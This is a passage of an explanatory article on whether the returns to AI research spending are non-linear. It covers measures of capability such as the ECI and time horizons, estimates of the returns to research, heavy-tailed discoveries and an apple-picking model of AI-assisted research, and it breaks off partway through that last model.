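# Non-linear returns to AI research investment and sudden gains in capability

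## What research money buys and how progress is measured

Returns to AI research investment are the gains in AI capabilities that result from research spending. They are linear if doubling the spending always doubles the gain, and there are several reasons to think they are not. Good ideas may get harder to find as a field matures, making each gain cost more than the last. A rare discovery may bring years' worth of ordinary progress at once. A shortage of one input, such as computing hardware, may stall research no matter how much is spent on the others. And AI systems that do research may help build better AI systems, which then do research even faster. The combined effect of these factors affects how soon, and how abruptly, developers could build general AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.

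*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of steps from money to capability. A developer's budget buys people and computing power, or compute. Training compute (T) is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas, many of which never reach a released model. Some compute also runs AI systems that write code or do other work for the researchers. Research effort (R) consists of the researchers, the experimental compute and the compute that runs these AI systems.

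Research effort produces better methods, which are usually measured by algorithmic efficiency (A). A doubles when a developer needs half as much training compute to reach a fixed level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Multiplying A by training compute (T) gives effective compute, and capability rises with it. A model trained with methods twice as efficient should be about as capable as one trained with the old methods and twice the compute.

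Data fits this scheme less neatly. Datasets for general-purpose models recently grew 2.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), but developers increasingly use compute to generate training data, especially for models that reason step by step. The same study cites some evidence that developing new algorithms takes large amounts of compute. Spending on compute can therefore also produce data or efficiency gains, so the stages of the chain are less distinct in a real company's accounts.

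### How the money divides

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or a tenth, went to the final training runs of the models it released. Epoch based the total on press reports of OpenAI's figures for investors, which gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years" in its books, so Epoch assumed two years, doubled the research figure and added it to the training figure. It then estimated the cost of the final runs model by model. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which gives a range of $130 million to nearly $1.2 billion. The one-tenth share is therefore uncertain, though even the high figure is less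 than a quarter of the total.

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares that spending with the estimated cost of the companies' released models. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million research compute budget and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million budget. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and unreleased models. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the operations performed than of the money spent, because chips sit idle more during experimental work, between runs and while researchers look for bugs.

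The split between experiments and final training runs matters because the published cost of training a model leaves out most of the cost of learning how to train it. Denain and Wu reason that a company behind the frontier can copy what works, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

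Salaries are also a large expense. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Cottier and colleagues that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' pay, but they found no public figures for spending on the compute that runs AI systems on research work.

Budgets have grown a great deal since 2024, but the newer figures are mostly totals. OpenAI's research compute spending was on track to reach about $9 billion in 2025, but Epoch AI points out that the company trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Judging OpenAI's research effort by the size of its flagship's training run would therefore have suggested a decline. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute of all kinds for 2026, roughly triple the year before. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to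 Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Both totals include the cost of serving customers.

### Two measures of capability

Capability has no natural unit, so researchers mostly measure it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark is useful for only a short time. Models score near zero on it at first and near 100% a few years later, and at either extreme researchers can't tell from the scores which models are better.

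The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by merging many benchmarks into one scale. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who assumed that every score follows the same simple rule:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. The slope α is large for a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard, because scores on it rise steeply over a narrow range of capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The capability values of two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, because other models share benchmarks with both.

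The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI chose them so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80.

A single score does not show where a model is stronger or weaker. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicts on a coding benchmark, and that several did worse on one that involves images. The index also leaves out speed and price, its benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and developers can train models with particular tests in mind. A high score does not guarantee useful work either. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

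A more basic complaint is that modelling assumptions determine the scale's intervals, much as they do for IQ. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point in reply to Epoch, which holds that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The complaint seems right, since the even spacing comes from the choice of curve. This matters little for rankings but more for any claim that progress has sped up, because a scale that stretches towards the top would produce the same pattern.

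The time horizon has the advantage of a unit that everyone understands. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in a paper by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays software engineers to do each task against the clock, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the chance of success p on a task that takes people a time t:

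ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so t = 2^(a/b). OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The paper found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The measure uses a 50% success rate, but many jobs demand better than 80%. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as roughly 55 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%. Nearly all the tasks are software tasks that a program can mark. *BRIDGE* (2026) notes that the people timed on them knew the field but not the particular task. An employee who already knows the code may therefore need much less than an hour for a task rated at one hour.

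Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found two further problems. First, METR lacked usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Second, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Difficulty for AI barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Since o3 was already past that range, this second problem affects comparisons with 2023 models more than comparisons among recent ones.

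The two measures agree fairly well. A linear fit between the 2025 paper's capability scores and the logarithm of the time horizon explains 85% of the variation between models. When Epoch launched the ECI, five ECI points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon.

### Logarithms and elasticity

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications rather than equal additions, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. The natural logarithm, written ln, measures how many times a quantity has multiplied by about 2.718. Doubling a quantity adds 0.69 to its logarithm, and a tenfold rise adds 2.3. Because ln(A × T) equals ln A + ln T, the contributions of better methods (A) and bigger training runs (T) can be added together.

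An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. With an elasticity of 1, doubling the input doubles the output, but with an elasticity of 0.5, it raises the output by 41%, and doubling the output takes four times the input. The most important elasticity for research spending is the returns to research (r), the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from one percent more research effort.

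### A curve, a jump or a loop

"Non-linear progress" can mean any of three things. The simplest is that each extra dollar of spending adds either less capability than the one before or more, so the curve of capability against spending flattens or steepens. The change need not be sudden, and a forecaster who knew the shape of the curve could use it to predict future capability from spending.

A jump, or discontinuity, is a one-off gain far above the earlier trend. It is naturally measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a new model that scored 42 points above the previous best would be a three-year jump. Progress might well return to 14 points a year afterwards.

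A feedback loop changes the rate of AI progress. More capable AI adds to research effort, which raises algorithmic efficiency and makes the next models more capable. A weak loop increases the rate only modestly, but a strong enough one produces acceleration, a lasting rise in the rate of progress, even if the number of researchers and chips never grows.

Telling these apart in real data takes time. Ho and colleagues simulated a world in which capability growth suddenly doubles, and their method usually caught the change within two or three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulated worlds where nothing had changed. A flagged acceleration, such as the one Epoch AI dates to April 2024, therefore needs support from other evidence.

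### The smooth baseline

Before invoking jumps or loops, it is worth asking how much progress steady growth in the inputs would produce. Across past models the ECI has risen in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues put the slope at about 6.5 points per natural-log unit and assume that efficiency counts the same as compute:

ECI = 6.5 × ln(A × T) + a constant

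A tenfold increase in effective compute is 2.3 natural-log units and adds about 15 points, at 6.5 points per unit. The cited estimates are that training compute grows 4- to 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. If compute grows 4.5-fold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. Compute then contributes 6.5 × ln 4.5, or 9.8 points, and efficiency 6.5 × ln 3, or 7.1 points, for a total of about 17 points a year.

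The observed figure is about 14, which is close given the quality of the inputs. Both growth estimates use data up to 2024, and developers have published little about training compute since. If efficiency still triples every year, training compute would have to grow only about 2.9-fold a year to sustain a 14-point pace. GPT-5's smaller training run makes some slowdown in compute growth plausible.

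The slope is uncertain too. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a line fitted through models of different dates can attribute to compute some of the gains that came from better methods. Ho and colleagues avoided this by comparing large and small models within three families from Meta, each trained with a single recipe. Converting their results to ECI points using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 gives an average slope of about 4 rather than 6.5, which lowers the baseline to about 10 points a year. They also estimated a faster efficiency gain, about 6-fold a year, which raises the baseline back to 13, but the estimates from the three families ranged from 1-fold to 50-fold. The average pace since 2024 falls within the smooth baseline's range of 10 to 17 points a year, so a jump or a loop is not needed to explain it, though errors this wide could hide a modest one.

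Whether such returns count as diminishing depends on the measure. A tenfold rise in effective compute adds 15 points to the ECI. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, that is three doublings, so ten times the compute lets models complete tasks eight times as long. This is an elasticity of about 0.9, which is close to proportional. Returns diminish much more sharply on the ECI itself, where every further 15 points takes another tenfold rise. Better methods and cheaper chips provide some of that rise, but budgets have had to multiply too. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending has been growing about 3-fold a year at OpenAI and 4-fold at Anthropic, while the index has climbed by roughly the same number of points each year.

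## Why each further gain usually costs more research

A developer can buy more training compute at a known price. Better methods are harder to budget for, because someone has to discover them, and past discoveries affect the cost of the next one. Economists often describe this with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Applied to AI, it links the growth of algorithmic efficiency (A) to research effort (R):

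growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much faster A grows when more people work on it at once. At λ = 1, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate. When λ is below 1, doubling effort less than doubles the growth rate, because teams working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a pooled analysis of earlier studies that found fairly strong losses of this kind.

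The exponent β (beta) represents the depletion of ideas. At β = 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that a given research effort can produce. Each idea can be found only once, and researchers tend to find the easy ones first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples from language models: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. A developer that has done both has to look for something harder. If discoveries instead made later ones easier, β would be negative.

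### The returns to research

Suppose A grows at a steady rate. Then R^λ × A^(−β) must stay constant, which requires λ times the growth rate of R to equal β times the growth rate of A. The returns to research (r) follow directly:

r = λ / β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

When λ = 1, Jones's equation implies that A eventually grows in proportion to cumulative research raised to the power r. Doubling cumulative research therefore multiplies A by 2^r, which is 1.74 at r = 0.8 and 2.30 at r = 1.2.

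By the same relation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, or 2.4 times as much at r = 0.8 and 1.8 times as much at r = 1.2. The research needed per doubling would stay constant only if β were zero. At r = 1, it grows at the same rate as A, a threshold that becomes important once AI does the research.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The first doubling of efficiency takes 2 research papers, the second 6 and the third 18. Because the number of papers needed triples each time, r is 0.63. If it rose by only half each time, r would be 1.71.

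A developer that wants steady progress must therefore keep expanding its research. Tripling A every year at r = 0.8 requires research effort to grow by a factor of 3^(1/0.8), or about 3.9, each year. Over five years, A would grow 243-fold and research effort almost a thousandfold. At r = 1.2, effort would have to grow 2.5-fold a year, or about a hundredfold over five years. If effort stopped growing, progress would slow but not stop. At r = 0.8 and λ = 1, a doubling that took one year would be followed by one that took 2.4 years and another that took 5.7.

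### Evidence from the wider economy

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a measure of technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. For the whole US economy, the measure was total factor productivity, the output produced from a given amount of labour and capital. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing investment in intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers.

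Total factor productivity grew by an average of 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research input grew by 5.15% a year. Over that period, productivity rose about 2.5-fold and research input nearly 30-fold. Dividing the annual growth rate of productivity by that of research input gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' own central estimate, which assumes λ = 1, is a β of 3.1 and an r of 0.32. With a β of 3.1, each doubling of productivity requires almost nine times as much research as the one before.

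"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also found falling research productivity in individual industries, from agriculture to semiconductors. Doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But research can still bring large gains in a field where ideas are getting much harder to find. Chips improved enormously over those decades, so their r is high. Davidson's estimates, which Forethought cites, are about 7 for computing hardware historically and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though both may be somewhat too high.

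The estimate of 0.32 for the whole economy is also uncertain. Erdil and colleagues refitted the data with a statistical model that allows for random variation, and got an r of about 0.25. But research input and productivity had risen so steadily together that 67 years of data gave only as much information for telling λ and β apart as about three independent observations. The fit could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured research input had no effect on productivity. Most people would reject that on other grounds, but the case for diminishing returns then depends partly on those grounds. Even a precise estimate for the whole economy would be a poor guide to AI, because returns vary so much between fields.

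### Estimates for software

Software is a closer comparison. Erdil and colleagues estimated r in five areas. For chess, they used Stockfish, a free program whose developers record how much each update improves its play. They converted those improvements into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research input by the number of tests run each day on proposed changes. This gave them 255 data points on efficiency between 2013 and 2024.

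For the other four areas, the only data on progress was an average rate over several years. Erdil and colleagues measured input in these areas by the number of authors publishing. They began with a wide range of plausible values for r, from about 0.03 to 37, and narrowed it using the single observation available.

| Area | Growth in efficiency | Central estimate of r | 90% range | r by simple division |
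|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 55% a year | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | doubled every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (practice needed to learn a task) | doubled every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | doubled every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | doubled every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

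The chess range in the table follows from the published standard error of 0.15. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and the data behind it are especially rough. The two-year doubling time is based on the usual doubling time for hardware and another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

Chess also shows how simple division can mislead. The program's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value. Division treats all of the progress as a result of the growth in testing, but a constant number of tests would also have produced some progress. The fitted λ was only 0.39, so extra tests sped up progress only a little. Cause and effect could also run the other way, if volunteers run more tests when the program seems easy to improve.

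Researchers disagree about which of these areas gives the most reliable estimate of r. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives most weight to chess because it has the best data, and the estimate for chess is just below 1. Eth and Davidson give more weight to computer vision because it is closer to modern AI, and the central estimate for computer vision is well above 1. They also argue that this estimate leaves out two kinds of gain. Techniques applied after a model's main training multiply the effect of better training, which could as much as double r. New abilities, as opposed to more efficient versions of old ones, could raise r by a similar amount.

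These adjustments bring Forethought's best guess to between 1 and 4, or 0.5 to 2 if the supply of computing hardware stopped growing. Both adjustments are reasonable in direction, but their size is a judgement, and no data in the study show that either is close to two. Without the adjustments, the case for an r well above 1 in AI rests mostly on one observation from computer vision.

### How fast algorithmic efficiency grows

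Estimating r for language models requires a growth rate for A, and the published rates differ widely. The standard historical figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses more than 200 results from models published between 2012 and 2023, all tested on predicting the next word in two standard collections of text. The compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every 8 months, so efficiency roughly tripled each year. The 95% range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

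Later estimates are mostly higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite 3.5-fold a year from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) and 10-fold from Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about 4-fold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The highest figure is in the title of MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

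The estimates differ partly because they cover different parts of the process. The 2024 study covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The 3.5-fold and 10-fold figures are for the whole process, including later training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason step by step. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single techniques applied after pretraining often improved performance on particular kinds of task as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would.

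The estimates also measure different things. MIRI's figure measures how quickly the least training compute used to reach each level of capability has fallen, which shows how fast followers catch up. A follower can copy published methods and train on the output of stronger models, so the compute it needs probably falls faster than the compute needed for a new advance at the frontier. MIRI's figure also depends on how much weight its author chose to give each level.

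Some methods also help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports much smaller gains at low compute. Cunningham and colleagues give its pretraining rates as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The recent figures also depend on outsiders' guesses about training compute, and the 95% range for the 3.5-fold estimate runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

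The choice of growth rate has a large effect on r. The table shows the r that each growth rate would imply if research effort tripled every year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly growth of A | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | the whole process | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
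| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | training compute for a given score on a merged capability scale | 6-fold | 1.6 |
| Ho, 2026 | the whole process | 10-fold | 2.1 |
| MIRI | catching up with earlier models | 60-fold | 3.7 |

In principle, the most relevant figure for r is the one for the whole development process, because a company's research staff and computing budget cover every stage. But the older pretraining figure is based on much better data, so an r of about 1 is the best-supported value for now, though 2 would not be surprising.

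### Measuring research effort

Measuring the growth of R is no easier. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of its inputs, weighting each by its share of spending. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown 2- to 3-fold a year, and the total supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. From this, they assume that R roughly triples each year. They divide this by the threefold growth in A to get an r of 1. They call this calculation very rough.

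Tadepalli also gets an r close to 1, using a different method. Tadepalli measures the growth of A mainly by how fast the computing needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance falls, which a study of open models' prices estimates at 3.2-fold a year. Averaging that with three estimates based on training, one as low as 1.1-fold, gives 2.5-fold. Research effort (R) is measured by the number of staff, which grows about 2.4-fold a year. These figures give an r of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Counting experimental compute as well would raise the growth of R to about 3.2-fold and lower r to 0.8.

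Dividing growth rates gives the right answer only when both rates have been steady for some time. In chess, research input was growing too slowly to sustain the pace of progress, so the ratio came out too high. For AI companies, the 2026 ratio may come out too low, if research effort has sped up and the discoveries have yet to follow. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

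### Doubts about the data and the model

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay that Epoch AI published in November 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that the evidence is weaker still. Their own estimates of r for language models depended on how they measured research input. They got 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, when they used the number of published papers, and about 0.95 when they used OpenAI's staff and computing budget.

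Both measures of input are flawed. Counting papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" that language models took from computer vision, and counting one company's resources omits the academic research that the company draws on. Academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than a leading company's, so including them would lower the measured growth of R and raise the estimate of r. For output, researchers have only an average growth rate, so they have to assume that the rate of progress was constant. That assumption may have stopped holding when models that reason step by step arrived.

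Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the Jones model applies. Jones wrote it for economies where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but forecasters now use it for cases where research effort multiplies many times over within a few years. The model has no upper limit on how much work people can do in parallel. Even with λ well below 1, it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of A limits how much extra researchers can add, but it is harder to estimate from data.

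Another objection is that R makes quality and quantity interchangeable. Nobody knows how many average researchers would equal one exceptional researcher, or how many copies of a weaker AI system would equal a more intelligent one, or whether any number would.

Ho and Whitfill therefore propose an experiment to measure how much of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from better training data. Another would randomly assign researchers computing budgets of different sizes and compare how much each group improves its algorithms. A third would test whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones, though they admit this would be very expensive, since only a few companies can afford training runs at the frontier.

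Some of this work has begun. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, published the same month, is based partly on experiments of the third kind. It retrains older designs with and without particular innovations and compares the gains at different scales. At 2023 levels of compute, a single design change accounted for 72% of the measured progress on a logarithmic scale. This fits poorly with the Jones model, which assumes a steady flow of discoveries. An r fitted to a period with one such change may not hold for a period without one.

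Tadepalli's model is partly a response to the objection about quality and quantity. It separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute, so a million weak systems can't replace one that can do a harder task. But it still uses a Jones equation for the growth of technology and depends on the same uncertain estimates of efficiency growth.

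The randomised experiments seem to be furthest off. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues were still asking AI companies to run trials that vary the labour and experimental compute given to each team. They suggest using AI systems in place of human staff to make the trials cheaper. Asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both would be cheaper still. Their answers would be opinions, but managers can see budgets and results that outsiders have to guess.

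## Rare large discoveries and uneven progress

Jones's equation assumes a steady flow of discoveries, but discoveries differ greatly in value. If a few of them account for most of the progress, a laboratory that spends the same amount every year can make little progress for years and then a great deal at once.

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) models research as repeated draws from a probability distribution. Each draw is an idea for making some product, and it is useful only if it beats the best idea found so far for that product. An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), shows that the chance of this depends only on the number of previous draws and not on the distribution, so the hundredth idea has a 1 in 100 chance of being the best so far. The first hundred draws therefore produce about five useful ideas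 on average (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/100), and the next hundred produce only about 0.7 more.

The distribution does affect how large the records are. The best idea is only a few times better than a typical one in a thin-tailed distribution, such as the exponential, but can be hundreds of times better in a heavy-tailed one. The standard heavy-tailed example is the Pareto distribution, where the chance that an idea is worth more than v is v^(−a). Extreme values are more common when the tail exponent a is smaller.

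Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, finds that after K draws the best idea has improved in proportion to ln K if ideas are drawn from an exponential distribution, and in proportion to K^(1/a) if they are drawn from a Pareto distribution. The Pareto result has the same form as Jones's older equation with λ = 1 and 1/a in place of r, so the smooth equation can describe the average result of a very uneven process.

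### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory tests 100 ideas and can use them all together, so their values add up. A typical value for the k-th best idea is the value that a random idea exceeds with probability k/100. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, this is ln(100/k), so the best idea is worth 4.6, the second best 3.9 and the fiftieth 0.7. For a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 0.8, it is (100/k)^1.25, and the same three ideas are worth 316, 133 and 2.4.

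| Ideas tested | Best idea's share of the total, thin tail | Best idea's share of the total, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 42% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 26% |

If the distribution of gains from individual ideas has a thin tail, a laboratory's total gain soon becomes predictable as it tests more ideas, because no single idea matters much. With a heavy tail, even a laboratory that tests 1,000 ideas typically gets a quarter of its gains from one of them. Two such laboratories with equal budgets and equally good staff could get very different results by luck.

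### How skewed the returns are

A tail exponent of 0.8 is realistic for the money that inventions earn. In *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000) collected data on patents, start-ups and new drugs. They measured the share of total value that came from the top tenth of each sample, and estimated the tail exponent from roughly the most valuable quarter.

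| Sample | Size | Share of value in the top 10% | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| German patents on US inventions | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Patents licensed by Harvard | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Patents licensed by six US universities | 350–466 a year | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Start-ups, two samples | 383 and 670 | 62% and 59% | 0.97 and 0.90 |
| Technology companies after joining the stock market | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
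| New drugs, 1970s and 1980s | 98 and 66 | 55% and 48% | 1.22 and 1.36 |

A Pareto distribution with an exponent below 1 has no finite average, so spreading money over more projects does not reliably steady the return. Real values are finite, and a somewhat less extreme distribution, the log-normal, fits most of the samples better over their full range. But diversification is still unreliable in practice. An investor who put $1,000 into each of the 110 technology companies would have had $534,580 by the end of 1995, about 7% more than from the same investments in the NASDAQ index. Three companies, Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen, accounted for 39% of that total. The investments in the other 107 would together have been worth about a third less than the same money in the index.

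The risk of failure does not explain this skew. Scherer and colleagues cite earlier research on 16 corporations in which about 27% of projects succeeded technically, reached the market and earned an adequate return. When they simulated firms with similar odds and equal potential profits, the top tenth earned only 24% of total profits. The opportunities must therefore differ widely in size, or markets must magnify small differences between them.

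Markets seem to contribute to the unevenness of profits. Among the most valuable technology companies, the tail exponent fell from 1.25 in 1987 to 0.72 in 1995 (a lower exponent means a more skewed distribution), as share prices moved almost at random long after the companies had launched their first products. The business school IESE (2026) also reports that the patents with the largest economic gains are not the most technologically extreme ones. Profits are therefore only indirect evidence of how uneven technical progress is.

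Experiments on software avoid part of this problem because they measure the effect of each idea directly. In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) studied trials at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that showed different users different versions of a product. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a commentary on their work, quotes their finding that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of past gains. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) recommend running many small trials instead of a few large, precise ones when returns are this skewed, since a small trial is enough to reveal a very large effect. AI developers can follow this advice only if a method's benefit shows up in small training runs.

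### Why the total can still look smooth

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *How deviant recent AI progress lumpiness* that most of the value of innovation comes from many small innovations, in AI as elsewhere. This can be reconciled with the patent data, since the top tenth of 772 patents is still 77 patents, and a whole industry has many times more.

Jones offers some evidence for Hanson's view. If ideas come from a Pareto distribution, steady growth needs only a constant flow of valuable ideas, because each one is a large improvement, whereas a thin-tailed distribution requires the flow to keep rising. Kortum saw little trend in American patenting in his 1994 data, but Jones finds that patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all increased substantially over time. This supports the view that progress comes from many small ideas, although the counts also depend on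 how readily people patent and publish.

Forecasters usually plot AI progress on a logarithmic scale, and the logarithm of a Pareto-distributed quantity has a thin-tailed, exponential distribution. Gains that look very uneven in dollars can therefore look fairly regular on such a chart. In Kortum's model, the remaining randomness averages out across a huge number of products. A language model also has many parts that researchers can improve separately, but far fewer than an economy has products.

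A public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible gives a rough idea of how uneven AI progress is. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that contestants cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Three of those records cut the time by 32%, 30% and 21%. On a logarithmic scale, these three account for about 28% of the total improvement, seven times what they would if all records contributed equally, but no single record accounts for more than about 11%. This is much less skewed than the patent data or the result in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, where one design change supplied most of the measured gain. The contestants borrowed many of their methods from other projects, so their records may arrive more regularly than original discoveries do.

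Researchers' incentives also make measured progress smoother. Ryan Greenblatt's *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* gives the example of batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the signals inside a neural network within a suitable range. Removing it from later image-recognition models would have made them much worse. Yet the system described in the paper that introduced it lowered the best error rate on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Greenblatt thinks the researchers probably stopped improving their system once they had beaten the record. Other teams could then gain the rest of the benefit gradually.

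Researchers also move into any part of AI development that starts to offer unusually good returns, until those returns fall back. Cunningham and Shetty expect this to keep the returns to human labour roughly equal across different parts of the work.

But researchers can only move towards opportunities they know about. A commenter on Greenblatt's post replies that nobody can be sure researchers have searched efficiently for possible discoveries, so a simple and powerful idea could turn up late. The same commenter concedes that researchers in well-funded fields do seem to search efficiently, with relativity as a possible exception. In the training competition, a pattern of connections published for image processing in 2015 cut the time by 8% when someone tried it in November 2024. Neural networks are a much bigger example. Most of the field had largely discarded them, and only a minority worked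 on them for decades, though a lack of computing power may explain much of that delay.

Another commenter points out that the largest steps tend to come early in a technology's development, so the disagreement is partly about how mature AI already is. Greenblatt himself warns against assuming that smooth benchmark results will continue when investment is much higher and researchers have different incentives.

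### The apple-picking model

AI systems that search for improvements could make progress uneven in another way. Cunningham and Shetty compare research to picking apples. People can reach every apple on the tree but pick slowly. An AI system picks faster for the same money but reaches only the lower branches, which hold a share h of the apples. If a developer spends H on people and M on AI, then:

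share of apples left = h × e^(−pH − qM) + (1 − h) × e^(−pH)

Here p and q are the rates at which people and AI find apples per unit of spending. M appears only in the first term, so AI can never pick the share 1 − h on the upper branches.

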